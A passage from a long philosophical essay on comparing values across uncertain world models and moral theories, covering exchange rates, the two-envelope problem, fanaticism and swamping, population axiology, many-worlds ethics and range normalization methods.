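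An agent can face this problem with its own preferences. Reducing Suffering quotes an example from Alex Mennen about someone who ranks three outcomes but doesn't know how far apart they are. The gap between worst and best is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times the gap between worst and middle. The person must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best and an 80% chance of the worst. If the worst outcome is set to 0 and the middle to 1, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 1.2 to 1. If the worst is set to 0 and the best to 1, the middle outcome has the higher expected utility, 0.3 to 0.2.

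Whether the paradox affects N and W therefore depends on where their utilities came from. An agent that has always cared about people's lives, and is unsure only how many there are, has one utility function measured in lives, so k is 1 and C is the right choice. An agent whose utilities for W came from a different source, or who is unsure whether distant lives matter as much as nearby ones, has two utility functions. The agent in the branching example also has two, because it knows how the measure divides and is unsure only how to value the result. If its utility function definitely counted every child fully, and it was unsure only whether physics produces one child or a thousand, then 500.5 against 2 would be the correct comparison and there would be no argument in the other direction.

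### Holding our own experience fixed

Some researchers who estimate how much various animals can suffer have tried to turn moral uncertainty into factual uncertainty. They argue we should hold the value of human experience fixed, because we know it directly. Everyone knows how bad a burn feels without knowing how many neurons produce the feeling, and a discovery about neurons wouldn't make the burn hurt more or less. On this account, theories about brain size are rival explanations of something familiar, and we don't know how much of it occurs in an elephant. The human's value stays at 1 and the value of the two elephants together is either 1/2 or 2, which averages 1.25, so helping the elephants has the higher expected value.

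One objection is that an intelligent alien could reason in the same way from its own experience and conclude that humans matter more than aliens. That might be tolerable, since each side has evidence that the other lacks. A stronger version involves a human with amnesia who can't remember any pleasure or pain, and who thinks an alien's experiences are equally likely to be half or twice as intense as a human's. Without a remembered experience whose value can be held fixed, this person has no reason to favour either, and would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. When the memories return, the person fixes the value of human experiences, however intense they turn out to be, and calculates that the alien's are worth 1.25 times as much in expectation. The person then pays two pennies to switch back, and so predictably loses a penny overall.

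Defenders reply that the odds of half and double can't stay equal whatever the person discovers. Suppose the person thinks that experience has only two possible intensities, one double the other. If their own turns out to be the stronger, the alien's can't be double it. This seems to be the right answer to the amnesia case, but it requires a prior view about how intense experience could be, which few people who make these comparisons start with. The two-envelope problem can also recur within human experience. Someone unsure whether a pleasure matters half or twice as much as an ambition could hold the value of either one fixed.

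Experience doesn't help with branching universes, because today's universe is both a child of yesterday's and the parent of tomorrow's, and life feels the same on both sides of a split. An agent that always fixes the value of its present universe at 1 will decide today to wait, by 500.5 to 2. Tomorrow, in one of the child universes, it will calculate 1001 to 1000 in favor of having acted and regret waiting.

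The lives of the people nearby feel the same whether N or W is correct, which supports giving those people the same value in both models. To reach policy C, the agent must also give that value to the distant people in W. This is easy if the distant people have experiences like ours and experiences are all that matters, but harder if the agent thinks that duplicates or branches might count for less.

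### Uncertainty about specific values

Carr's 2020 paper *Normative Uncertainty Without Theories* suggests that the agent should stop dividing its credence among theories. It should divide it among claims about how good particular options really are. These claims get their meaning from one another: an act might be acceptable but nothing to applaud, or wrong but not evil, or monstrous. The agent stipulates a number for each degree and works out

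E(a) = Σ cr(the true value of a is r) × r

for each act a, where cr is its credence. Every claim is about the same thing, the true value of the act, so no conversion between theories appears in the sum.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the agent still has to justify putting its numbers on one scale. Aboodi imagines someone who is unsure whether to eat fish because the philosophers Peter Singer and W. D. Ross would disagree about it. On a new blog, Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of a function F₁. In a newly discovered manuscript, Ross recommends doing the same with F₂. This person has two functions and no theories, as Carr's method requires, but has no reason to think that F₁ and F₂ use the same unit.

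According to Aboodi, the method works when the agent builds all the hypotheses itself and keeps one unit in mind throughout. In another example, Inti has conflicting intuitions about fish. If animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, because she would be frustrated. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still −1, because the frustration is just as bad, but eating it is −6. With equal credences, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has −1, so she should avoid it. Inti's frustration sets the common scale because it is equally bad under both hypotheses, although Aboodi doesn't regard that agreement as essential to the case. The conclusion is also fairly robust, since if we multiply the second pair of numbers by a factor k, avoiding the fish is better whenever k is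 above 0.4.

Aboodi suspects that Carr's method works only where one could have compared the theories anyway. That seems right. In practice, if an agent writes the utilities for N and W itself, comparing each result with saving one neighbour, both columns will be in the same unit. If it instead receives the columns from two separate designers, it is in the same position as the reader with F₁ and F₂.

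### A universal scale

MacAskill has defended a more ambitious view, that value is like electric charge. The size of a coulomb is a convention, but whether one particle has more charge than another is a fact about the world. Similarly, there could be a universal scale of choiceworthiness, on which each theory assigns every option an absolute amount. Two theories could then agree about every choice even if one was an *amplified* version of the other, with differences in choiceworthiness between options a hundred times as large. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that amplified theories are possible.

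On this view, asking for k means asking which version of W is correct, and the agent can have credences about that as about anything else. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in a single version of N, 0.2 in a W where lives count as much as they do in N, and 0.2 in a W where they count for a thousandth as much. It may then average the two rates, 1 and 0.001, to get 0.5005, so it should choose C. Another agent might have credence 0.4 in a single version of W and split the other 0.6 equally between an N where a life counts as much as in W and an N where it counts a thousand times as much. That agent should choose A. A universal scale makes these different beliefs rather than two descriptions of the same state of mind, so the two-envelopes problem disappears.

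We lack a way to measure the absolute amounts. Physicists can compare charges by observing how strongly particles attract or repel each other. But an agent certain of W would make the same choices under every amplified version of it, so we couldn't tell from its choices which version it believed. Strength of feeling may provide some evidence, as when Laura comes to find theft outrageous, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell from their feelings whether a nearby life is worth 30 distant ones or 200.

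### Reading the rate from choices under uncertainty

In *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, Riedener (2015) derives the scale from a ranking of options under uncertainty, whereas the earlier methods try to find the scale first and use it to rank the options. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, and the options Riedener ranks are bets whose results depend on which axiology is true. In an example from Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, a demon who knows the truth builds a button that makes an animal suffer if one particular axiology is true and does nothing otherwise. Nobody will ever find such a button, but it still makes sense to ask whether pressing it would be worse than pressing another.

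The theorem assumes that each axiology's own ranking meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the ranking under uncertainty does too:

- *Transitivity*: if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- *Completeness*: for any two bets, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Independence*: if a is better than b, then a chance of a is better than the same chance of b, when the rest of the gamble is identical.
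- *Continuity*: if a is better than b, and b is better than c, then some gamble between a and c is better than b, and some other gamble between them is worse than b.

A *Pareto condition* relates how good bets are according to each axiology to how good they are under uncertainty. If two bets involve the same credences and are equally good according to every axiology that might be true, they are equally good under uncertainty. If two bets involve the same credences and one is at least as good as the other according to all of these axiologies and better according to at least one, it is better under uncertainty.

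Given these conditions, there is a function u(i, x) that assigns a number to each outcome x under each axiology i. The numbers under each axiology represent that axiology's own ranking, and the ranking under uncertainty follows the expected value of u. The numbers can be changed only by multiplying them all by one positive constant and adding another constant to them all. Rescaling the numbers for one axiology alone would change the ranking under uncertainty, so the function contains an exchange rate. The paper's version of the theorem also derives the agent's credences. It uses a further set of bets that don't state the probabilities of the axiologies, and a condition that keeps the two sets of judgements consistent.

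Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in N and 0.4 in W, and is indifferent between A and C. Policy A yields 10 if N is correct, and C yields 1000 if W is correct, so 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 1000 × k, and k is 0.015. This commits the agent to choosing B, which totals 8.1 against 6 for each of the others. Preferring A to B would contradict that indifference, because it requires k to be below about 0.0055.

The conditions also rule out some rival ways of choosing. Gracely's advice to follow only the most credible theory violates the Pareto condition, because it treats C and D as equally good when they are equal in N, although D is far worse in W. Letting W break ties makes C better than D but violates Continuity. Let E be a policy that costs the neighbours one unit of utility in N. D is better than E, so Continuity requires some gamble between C and E to be better than D. But any chance of E, even one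 in a trillion, makes the gamble worse than D in N. The agent would therefore choose D, harming a vast number of distant people to avoid a negligible risk to a few nearby.

The exchange rate in Riedener's theorem comes from the agent's preferences, not from the two models. In the example, it came from the agent's indifference between A and C, which is the kind of judgement that an exchange rate was supposed to provide. Completeness assumes that the agent has such a judgement about every bet, including the strange ones. Riedener acknowledges that the theorem presupposes precise comparability, argues that some plausible axiologies may lack it, and extends the theorem to cover them. Riedener presents the resulting scale as an *explication*, a precise concept offered in place of a vague one, rather than as an analysis of what people already mean by comparing values across theories.

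The theorem is still useful to an agent that finds some bets easier to judge than others, because the agent can use the conditions to extend its easy judgements to the difficult ones. If its judgements place k between 0.01 and 0.02, it can already choose B. A range from 0.001 to 1 would not rule out A, B or C.

### Theories that only rank

For Carr, all of this belongs to the *easy problem* of intertheoretic comparison, in which every theory has a scale and only the conversion is missing. The *hard problem* arises when a theory has no scale. A merely ordinal theory, for example, ranks options from best to worst without giving the sizes of the gaps. If W implied only that C is better than B, B better than A, and A better than D, there would be no values such as 550 or 1000 to multiply by k.

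Inventing points for the ranking, such as 4 for C, 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for D, adds the assumption that the gap between C and B equals the gap between B and A. It also still requires an exchange rate, since A is best if a point is worth less than 3 units of N, B is best between 3 and 12, and C is best above 12. Reducing N to a ranking as well and combining the two rankings by a vote discards the information that the neighbours lose only 2 units out of 10 under B.

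*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should believe a merely ordinal theory. Carr compares donating $5000 to a malaria charity, donating $4999 to it, and bombing a school. An ordinal theory can rank these acts, but it can't imply both that the bombing is much worse than the smaller donation and that the smaller donation is only slightly worse than the larger one. Carr thinks it more plausible that some moral theories have partial scales, which distinguish large gaps from small ones without giving precise ratios. She represents such a theory with a set of utility functions, much as one would give Chile's latitude as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south.

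A decision rule can then permit any act that is best according to at least one function in the set. With two imprecise theories, however, the agent has to decide how to pair one theory's functions with the other's. In Carr's example, two equally probable theories each have two functions, and the agent must choose between acts X and Y. If we pair the functions one way, X has an expected value of 4.5 or 0 and Y has 1 or 2, so both acts are permissible. If we pair them the other way, X has 2.5 or 2 and Y has 1.5 in both cases, so only X is permissible. All the functions are already on a common scale, so an exchange rate can't determine which pairing is right.

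Including every possible pairing would avoid an arbitrary choice, but it would sometimes misrepresent the theories. Suppose two theories agree completely about the value of self-realization, which is imprecise, and one of them also values happiness. The theory that values happiness should always give the higher value to an outcome with both, but under some pairings it would give the lower one. Carr favours extending the 2020 paper's approach, with credences in claims such as "this act is imprecisely good, but definitely better than that one", so that the agent's beliefs include the comparisons from the start.

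Carr accepts that her approach will usually permit almost anything when a theory really is only ordinal. The set must contain every function that fits the ranking, however large or small its gaps. If W only ranked the four policies, some of these functions would favour A, some B and some C, so the agent could rule out only D.

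## Checking whether the model with larger stakes decides everything

Once an agent has picked an exchange rate, it can calculate how low its credence in one model must be before that model no longer determines the choice. If W would still determine the choice at a credence of one in a million, the rate allows swamping, which moral philosophers call *fanaticism*.

Consider two policies that the models rank differently. According to N, p is better than q by s_N. According to W, q is better than p by s_W. On the common scale, q has the higher expected utility when c_W × k × s_W is greater than c_N × s_N, or

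k × s_W / s_N > c_N / c_W

The left side is the ratio of W's stakes to N's, and the right side is the odds against W. If the agent has credence 0.01 in W and 0.99 in N, the odds are 99 to 1, so W prevails if its stakes are more than 99 times as large as N's.

Let one W unit be worth one N unit. Choosing B over A gives up 2 units in N and gains 550 in W, a ratio of 275. So A wins only if the odds against W are longer than 275 to 1, which means a credence in W below 1/276, or about 0.36%. Choosing C over B gives up 8 units in N and gains 450 in W, a ratio of 56.25, so C wins once the credence passes 1/57.25, or about 1.75%. Lower exchange rates raise both thresholds:

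| Value of one W unit | A is best if credence in W is below | C is best if credence in W is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N unit | 0.36% | 1.75% |
| 1/100 | 26.7% | 64% |
| 1/1000 | 78.4% | 94.7% |

The agent has 40% credence in W, which makes W a serious possibility, so choosing C doesn't count as swamping. But at a rate of 1, the agent would still choose C if its credence in W were 2%, even though it would then be 98% confident in a model where C achieves nothing.

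If there are more than two models, the relevant odds are those between the models that disagree. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe an agent with credence 0.999 in a theory on which every option is equally good, and 0.0005 in each of two other theories. This agent should choose as if it had credence 0.5 in each of the two. Likewise, an agent can ignore a world model in which its actions make no difference, because it loses nothing by doing so if that model is correct.

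### Stakes depend on what the agent can change

A model's stakes depend on how much the agent's choice can change, not on how much the model contains. If W includes a trillion people whom no policy affects, their wellbeing adds the same constant to every policy's utility and drops out of every comparison. The 1000 units that C gains in W come from the lives it saves there. If no policy could affect those distant people, C would gain nothing in W, however many of them there were. A small world can have large stakes if the agent could save or destroy all of it.

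A larger world can lower the stakes. If the agent cares about average wellbeing, helping one person matters less in a world of a billion people than in a world of a thousand.

### Why the Total View prevails in large populations

This effect is behind one of Greaves and Ord's results. They consider an agent that is unsure how the value of a population depends on its size and wellbeing. The main candidates are:

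| View | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total | average wellbeing × number of people |
| Average | average wellbeing |
| Variable value | average wellbeing × a function of the number that rises towards a ceiling |
| Presentism | total wellbeing of past and present people |
| Necessitarianism | total wellbeing of the people who will exist whatever the agent chooses |
| Critical Level | (average wellbeing − α) × number of people, for some fixed level α |

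The agent maximizes expected moral value, which is the credence-weighted sum from MEC applied to views about which outcomes are better. Greaves and Ord assume that each view measures how much better one outcome is than another, that it can compare any two populations and ranks them without cycles, and that its values don't depend on which outcome is actual. They also assume that exchange rates between the views exist, but don't specify them. The result holds for any rates that stay the same as the population grows.

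In the simplest case, the agent can add one person whose life is worth living but below the average. Suppose n people already exist with an average wellbeing of 50, and the new person would have 10. On the Total View, adding this person is an improvement of 10, whatever n is. On the Average View, it is a loss of 40/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The loss on the variable value views also shrinks towards zero. The new person makes no difference on presentism, because they don't exist yet, or on necessitarianism, because they will exist only if the agent adds them.

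So the ratio of stakes grows without limit and eventually exceeds any odds. Suppose the agent has credence 0.001 in the Total View and 0.999 in the Average View, and counts a unit of average wellbeing as worth a million units of total wellbeing. Adding the person is still better once the existing population passes about 4 billion. An agent split between the two views is therefore more likely to follow the Average View when the population is small. Variable value views were meant to capture the opposite pattern, in which extra people are good in a small population and less welcome in a large one.

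Greaves and Ord's other two cases involve many possible people. In one, the present generation can make itself slightly better off by risking human extinction. In the other, people can accept a lower quality of life to settle other planets. On the Total View, the expected gain from safety or settlement grows without limit as the possible future population grows. On some rival views, safety or settlement is worse, but only by an amount below a fixed ceiling, such as the cost to people alive now. The Total View therefore determines the choice again, at any credence above zero.

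Critical Level views complicate this, because their stakes also grow in proportion to the number of people. If the agent gives a unit of wellbeing the same value on both views, credence 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a Critical Level view combine as

0.4 × (average × number) + 0.1 × (average − α) × number = 0.5 × (average − α/5) × number

This is equivalent to credence 0.5 in a single Critical Level view with a critical level of α/5. Strictly speaking, this combined view prevails in large populations. If α is 20, the combined level is 4. Adding a vast number of people is then very good if their wellbeing is 10 and very bad if it is 3, even though lives at 3 are worth living.

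### What the proof depends on

This result depends on the fixed exchange rate. Suppose the agent instead resets the rate for each population, so that changing everyone's wellbeing by one unit always counts equally on the Total and Average Views. A unit of average wellbeing is then worth n + 1 units of total wellbeing, and the loss on the Average View from adding the person is always 40. The agent should therefore add the person only if its credence in the Total View is above 0.8, however large the population is.

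The proof also requires that opposition to avoiding extinction be bounded. A view could escape the result only by counting avoiding extinction as worse by an amount that grew without limit with the number of future people. The exact reverse of the Total View would do this, but Greaves and Ord call it completely implausible, and they doubt that any serious view outside the Critical Level family would do so.

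The result is harder to apply to world models because it holds the agent's credence fixed while the population grows. Greaves and Ord's agent is unsure about values, and the size of the population is part of the choice it faces. An agent comparing N and W is unsure about the size of the world, and may reasonably find larger worlds less likely. If models with ten times the stakes had a tenth of the credence, they would contribute no more than those with smaller stakes. If credence falls more slowly than stakes rise, the expected utilities may have no finite value.

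Greaves and Ord also ask whether real populations are large enough for the effect to matter. They compare the Total View with a view on which only present people count, and assume that both assign the same value to improving an existing person's life. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, and that giving up 0.1% of the present generation's lifetime wellbeing would cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The future contains 10,000 generations, so the sacrifice saves a tenth of a generation's wellbeing in expectation and gives up a thousandth. The Total View's stakes are therefore 99 times as large as the rival's, and it determines the choice at a credence of about 1%. This result depends heavily on how much the sacrifice reduces the risk. If the reduction were only one in ten million, the expected gain would equal the loss, and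 the Total View would rank the two options equally.

The ratio is much larger for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If setting them up lowers the quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century, the stakes are 100 million times as large on the Total View. They add that even with just ten settlements lasting a thousand years, the Total View would still prevail at any reasonable credence. By the same arithmetic, though, the ratio would be about 50 and the threshold about 2%, so that conclusion is much less secure.

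### Do branching worlds raise the stakes?

The many-worlds interpretation (MWI) seems to be a world model whose stakes keep growing. In *Ethics in Many Worlds*, Moorhouse imagines that each world splits into ten every day. You can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time, and neither visit has any lasting effect. If there is only one world, today's visit is better by three hours. If worlds branch, ten billion copies of you will enjoy a total of 20 billion hours at the later visit. The stakes are about 6.7 billion times larger if worlds branch, so you should wait if your credence in branching is more than about one in 6.7 billion. Moorhouse concludes that the option that is better under many-worlds will almost always win "unless your credence in MWI is stupidly small", and notes that real branching would happen far faster than once a day.

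This calculation values an hour in each future branch as much as an hour in today's world. As with the thousand branches in the previous section, holding a different universe's value fixed can change the answer. Several commenters on *Ethics in Many Worlds* argue that a branch's value should be proportional to its measure. The ten billion branches together have the same measure as today's world, so on this view the later visit is worth two hours in total, and both models favour going today.

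Moorhouse objects that an experience feels the same however small the measure of its branch. A commenter answers that measure is a way of counting experiences, much as a utilitarian multiplies the value of an experience by the number of people who have it. The commenter also points out that the theory predicts experimental results correctly only if it weights branches by measure, and that it would be strange to use different weights for value.

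Another commenter doubts that anyone can count branches. In a simple model, a quantum state is a list of numbers, and each nonzero number is a branch. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) has one branch, but (1, x, x, x) has four, even if x is too small for any instrument to detect. The total measure barely changes. This is a serious problem for Moorhouse's calculation, because an agent can't work out its stakes if an undetectable change could multiply them. The objection removes the branch count that made the stakes look so large, but it doesn't show that value follows measure.

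In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding denies that the number of worlds grows, comparing them to the strands of a rope rather than the branches of a tree. On this view, all the worlds exist from the start, and some are exactly alike for a while before they diverge. Vinding draws on the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that the number of distinguishable universes is vast but does not increase exponentially.

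In Moorhouse's example, the ten billion worlds would then already exist today, with an identical person making the same choice in each. The early visit yields 50 billion hours and the later one 20 billion. This model favours the same option as the single-world model, so the ratio of their stakes doesn't affect the choice. Vinding responds similarly to a call for extremely cautious driving. Multiplying the number of worlds doesn't change which way of driving causes the least expected suffering, and excessive caution has downsides in every world too.

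Moorhouse argues against the idea that the minds were there all along. Suppose we split every wire in a conscious machine in two to make two identical conscious machines. If both minds had existed in the original, then a machine whose wires could be split in two ten times over would already contain about a thousand minds, which Moorhouse finds absurd. That is a good reason not to count minds by the amount of material they are made of. But it isn't clear that the argument applies to quantum worlds, where the question is whether separate worlds exist before they become distinguishable.

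### Influencing richer universes

Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) considers even larger stakes. "Astronomical waste" is the value that would be lost if nobody used our universe's resources. Dai argues that a total utilitarian might do far more good in universes with much greater computing power. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark has proposed, some of those universes probably contain simulations of ours. Our descendants might escape such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in its software or its operators' psychology, or the operators might release them out of kindness or a wish for company. Our decisions could also matter in universes that never simulate us, if powerful beings there work out what we would do and act on the answer.

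A large universe matters here only as far as we can affect it. Suppose a richer universe is worth a thousand times as much as ours, but our best policy raises its chance of going well by one in a million, compared with one in a hundred for our own. The expected gain is 0.001 of our universe's value in the richer universe and 0.01 in ours, so we should concentrate on our own.

A commenter on the post also objects to how such ratios arise, arguing that if you have 10% credence that the two universes matter equally, you shouldn't conclude that the larger one matters a hundred times as much. Suppose the other 90% of your credence is that it matters a thousand times as much. The ratio of their average values then depends on which universe's value you fix at 1, which is the two-envelopes problem again. If you fix ours, the larger one is worth 900.1 on average. If you fix the larger one, ours is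 worth 0.1009 on average, and the ratio is only about 10.

The defence in the same discussion was a thought experiment in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 computing operations or 10 to the power of 10^120. Many total utilitarians would be at least a hundred times happier to learn that the larger figure was correct. For them, the ratio is legitimate because they have one utility function and are unsure only about a fact. The objection still applies to anyone who is unsure whether value grows with the size of a universe.

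Dai is uncertain whether the argument is a form of *Pascal's Mugging*, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger promises you any amount of utility you like in return for your wallet. You have some tiny credence that the mugger has magical powers, so if the promise is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. Dai recommends improving humanity's philosophical understanding first, partly by building AI that can help correct our mistakes, rather than doing the equivalent of handing over the wallet. We could then judge whether to pursue such universes at all.

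### Everyday precautions and Pascal's Mugging

Sensible people often let an unlikely possibility decide what they do. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Julia, who can save a little time by speeding around a blind corner. She thinks there is probably nobody in the road, but she should slow down because she might severely injure someone. Greaves and Ord point out that locking a bicycle makes sense even if the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%. People also insure their homes against disasters that will probably never happen. If this is the right way to treat unlikely facts, it seems the agent should accept W's influence even when its credence in W is low.

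For an agent with a single utility function measured in lives, this argument is convincing. At a 2% credence in W, policy C saves 20 lives in expectation, B saves 18.84 and A saves 9.8. Choosing C is the same kind of decision as insuring a house. The argument is weaker for an agent with two utility functions, who lacks the single set of values that Julia uses to compare a delay with an injury. *Moral Uncertainty* extends her case to Harry, who thinks animals probably don't matter but worries that eating meat might be a grave wrong. Harry's choice has the same structure only once he has decided how bad that wrong would be compared with a less enjoyable dinner.

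Everyday precautions also involve modest ratios. Greaves and Ord accept that expected utility seems to give the wrong answer in Pascal's Mugging, and they don't think a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is good should ever decide what we do. They suggest a correction only for extremely small probabilities of extremely large stakes. They think the extinction and settlement cases are closer to insurance, because a reasonable person should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or something like it. They are less comfortable with the implication that, for any population of very happy people, expected moral value ranks some far larger population higher, even if its members' lives are barely above the combined critical level. This follows from any credence above zero in the Total View, and they agree that it resembles the mugging.

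### Fairness to the losing model

Swamping isn't unfair to N, even though N has most of the agent's credence and no influence on the result, because a model has no interests. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, criticizes a rule that treats moral theories equally even when a choice matters much more according to one than another. The criticism seems right. If a choice matters greatly according to W and hardly at all according to N, giving them equal influence ignores relevant information.

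This answers the complaint about fairness but doesn't show that the stakes really are larger. It also assumes that the models belong to one agent. If two designers each supplied one column of utilities, fairness between people would matter, because either could reasonably object to an exchange rate that gave the other all the influence.

### An exchange rate that nobody discovered

A stronger objection is that the agent chose k, so it also chose how large W's stakes are. At a 40% credence, C wins if k is 1 and A wins if k is 1/1000. When reasonable rates lead to different policies, the choice of rate decides between them, so it is misleading to say that W's stakes did.

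This objection weakens as the difference in stakes grows. If all of W's utilities were a billion times larger, C would win at any k above about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so an agent could be very unsure of k and still be sure which policy to choose. To reject C, it would have to discount distant lives by a factor of tens of billions, and most reasons for counting a distant life somewhat less than a nearby one justify a much smaller discount. Caring about averages is an exception, because the discount then grows with the population. So the agent should check whether it is unsure about the size of a fixed discount, which a large enough world would outweigh, or about whether value grows with population at all.

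### Ever larger models

Whatever stakes W has, someone can propose a model with larger ones, just as the mugger can always promise more. Factual evidence gives some protection, because a world with more people must still fit what we observe, and extravagant stories usually explain our observations less well than ordinary ones. But some simple theories imply very large worlds, so an agent can't assume that credence always falls as fast as stakes rise.

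The protection is weaker for moral theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that an amplified theory, which only raises the stakes, relies on the same reasons as the original and is equally simple. Baker concludes that we have mostly raw intuition to tell them apart, and that we don't know that every extreme version is false. This is a problem for Greaves and Ord's suggestion of having very low credence in theories on which everything is a million times more important. Such a version has less influence than the original only if the agent's credence in it is less than a millionth of their credence in the original, and it is hard to see what would justify so large a difference.

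One possible answer is that amplification applies to both models. If the agent takes seriously a version of W in which everything matters a million times more, it should also consider a version of N amplified by the same factor. If it spreads its credence over amplified versions in the same way for both models, and the average amplification is finite, then both models' stakes grow by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. This works only if the agent has already matched the ordinary versions of N and W, for example by using an anchor. It also doesn't help when W contains more lives, because N by definition has only one small planet.

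### Credence that no longer matters

A simple case from Baker shows the drawback of accepting swamping. An agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which one option is worth 10 and another 5. It has credence 0.00001 in an extreme theory, on which the same options are worth 5 and 1,000,000. The stakes are about 200,000 times larger on the extreme theory, and the odds against that theory are about 100,000 to 1. If it accepts swamping, the agent should therefore take the second option, although it is almost certain that the first is better.

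The moderate theory can still decide between options that are equally good according to the extreme one. In the running example, a policy that saved as many distant lives as C and also helped the neighbours would be better than C. But exact ties will be rare if most actions have some small effect on the distant people. Baker adds that an agent who accepted swamping would have to make the study of high-stakes theories a top priority. If infinite stakes were possible, this would lead it from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. It would be strange if most of what the agent had learned about the likely state of the world mattered so little to what it should do.

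Baker reports several objections to the obvious remedy, which is to ignore any model whose credence is below some cutoff. Such rules would treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny as a guaranteed penny. They can also make an agent prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, or leave it open to a series of trades that is sure to lose money. Baker also considers letting the agent ignore whatever it knows to be false. The agent could then probably refuse to give the mugger its wallet, but it doesn't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false.

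The effect of a cutoff would also depend on how the agent divides up its models. It could split W into a million versions that differ only in the number of distant people, each with a credence of 0.0000004. With a cutoff of one in a million, it would ignore all of them and choose A, even though it still had 40% credence that the distant people existed. It could avoid this by adding up the credences of similar models before applying the cutoff, but it would need a rule for which models count as similar.

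## Giving each model an equal range over the same policies

An agent can prevent swamping without ignoring any of its models by rescaling the utilities so that the stakes are equally large in every model, then weighting each model by its credence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study methods that pick a statistical property of the utilities, such as their variance, and make it equal in every theory.

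The simplest property to equalize is the range, the gap between the best option and the worst. For the four policies, the range is 10 in N and 2000 in W, where C is worth 1000 and D is worth −1000. Dividing each model's utilities by its range, and weighting them by credences of 0.6 and 0.4, gives:

| Policy | Rescaled N | Rescaled W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.59 |
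| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | −0.20 |

Policy A wins narrowly. The exchange rate k is 10/2000, or 0.005, and B would overtake A at about 0.0055.

Like de Blanc's translation, this limits how far an improbable model can shift the comparison between two policies. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, shows why some such limit is needed in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He imagines an "exponential utilitarianism" that multiplies average wellbeing by 2 to the power of the population. If one option creates ten thousand people, the multiplier is about 10^3010, so this view's utilities, taken at face value, would determine the choice at almost any credence above zero.

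### Comparing policies instead of states

Rescaling needs options that have an expected utility under both models, and N and W share policies but not states. Armstrong uses the agent's deterministic policies, which never leave an action to chance, because policies are what the agent really controls. He excludes any utility function that gives every policy the same expected utility, because its range is zero and rescaling would divide by it.

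An outcome that is equally likely under every policy doesn't affect the range or the stakes. Even if W allowed for a catastrophe of this kind that was a trillion times worse than D, W's range would still be 2000.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a case that shows an advantage of whole policies over single acts. An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories and is about to read a paper with a new argument for one of them. The argument will raise the agent's credence in that theory to 0.6. The agent will then choose between going up and going down. Going up is worth 5 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other. Going down is worth 4 according to both.

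If the agent equalizes ranges within the choice it faces after reading, it always does what is best according to the more credible theory, which is to go up. If the first theory is correct, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so going up whatever the paper says has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if the second theory is correct. Always going down is worth 4 either way, so the agent's plan is worse according to both theories. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended acting on the most credible theory, uses this case to argue against that rule and extends the argument to methods that normalize.

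An agent avoids this result if it equalizes ranges over complete plans before reading the paper. Both theories have the same range over the four plans, and always going down has the highest total. If the agent keeps its original exchange rate, it will still prefer going down after reading the paper, by 4 to 3.4.

Averaging within a model causes a different problem, which Tarsney raised with MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. In the version in *Moral Uncertainty*, an agent has credence 4/9 in a theory on which three options, X, Y and Z, are worth 20, 10 and 0, and credence 5/9 in another theory, on which their values depend on a fact. That 5/9 consists of a 2/9 probability that the values are again 20, 10 and 0, and a 3/9 probability that they are 0, 10 and 20. The expected values on the second theory are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Their range is only 4, but equalizing stretches it to match the other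 theory's 20, so Z beats X by 5/9 to 4/9.

Suppose the agent then rules out the possibility that the second theory is correct and X is worth 20. Its credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and X beats Z. The agent has switched to X because it became less confident in a view on which X was best.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively respond by taking a single expectation over facts and theories together. The second theory's range is then 20 throughout, and X wins both before and after. But for world models, this means measuring the range over outcomes instead of policies, which brings back the problem of the remote catastrophe. An agent has to choose between a range that shrinks when it is unsure what its policies would do and a range that depends on outcomes it can hardly affect.

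### One decision at a time, or all of them

Suppose policy D, which the agent would never choose, becomes unavailable. W's range falls from 2000 to 1000, so k doubles to 1/100. The new totals are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.40 for C. The agent now picks B, although its credences and its preferences among the remaining policies have not changed. If C becomes unavailable too, the ranges shrink to 2 in N and 550 in W, and A beats B by 0.60 to 0.40.

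These reversals happen because the agent sets a new exchange rate for every set of options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call such methods *narrow*. A *broad* method sets the rate once, using all the decisions the agent might face.

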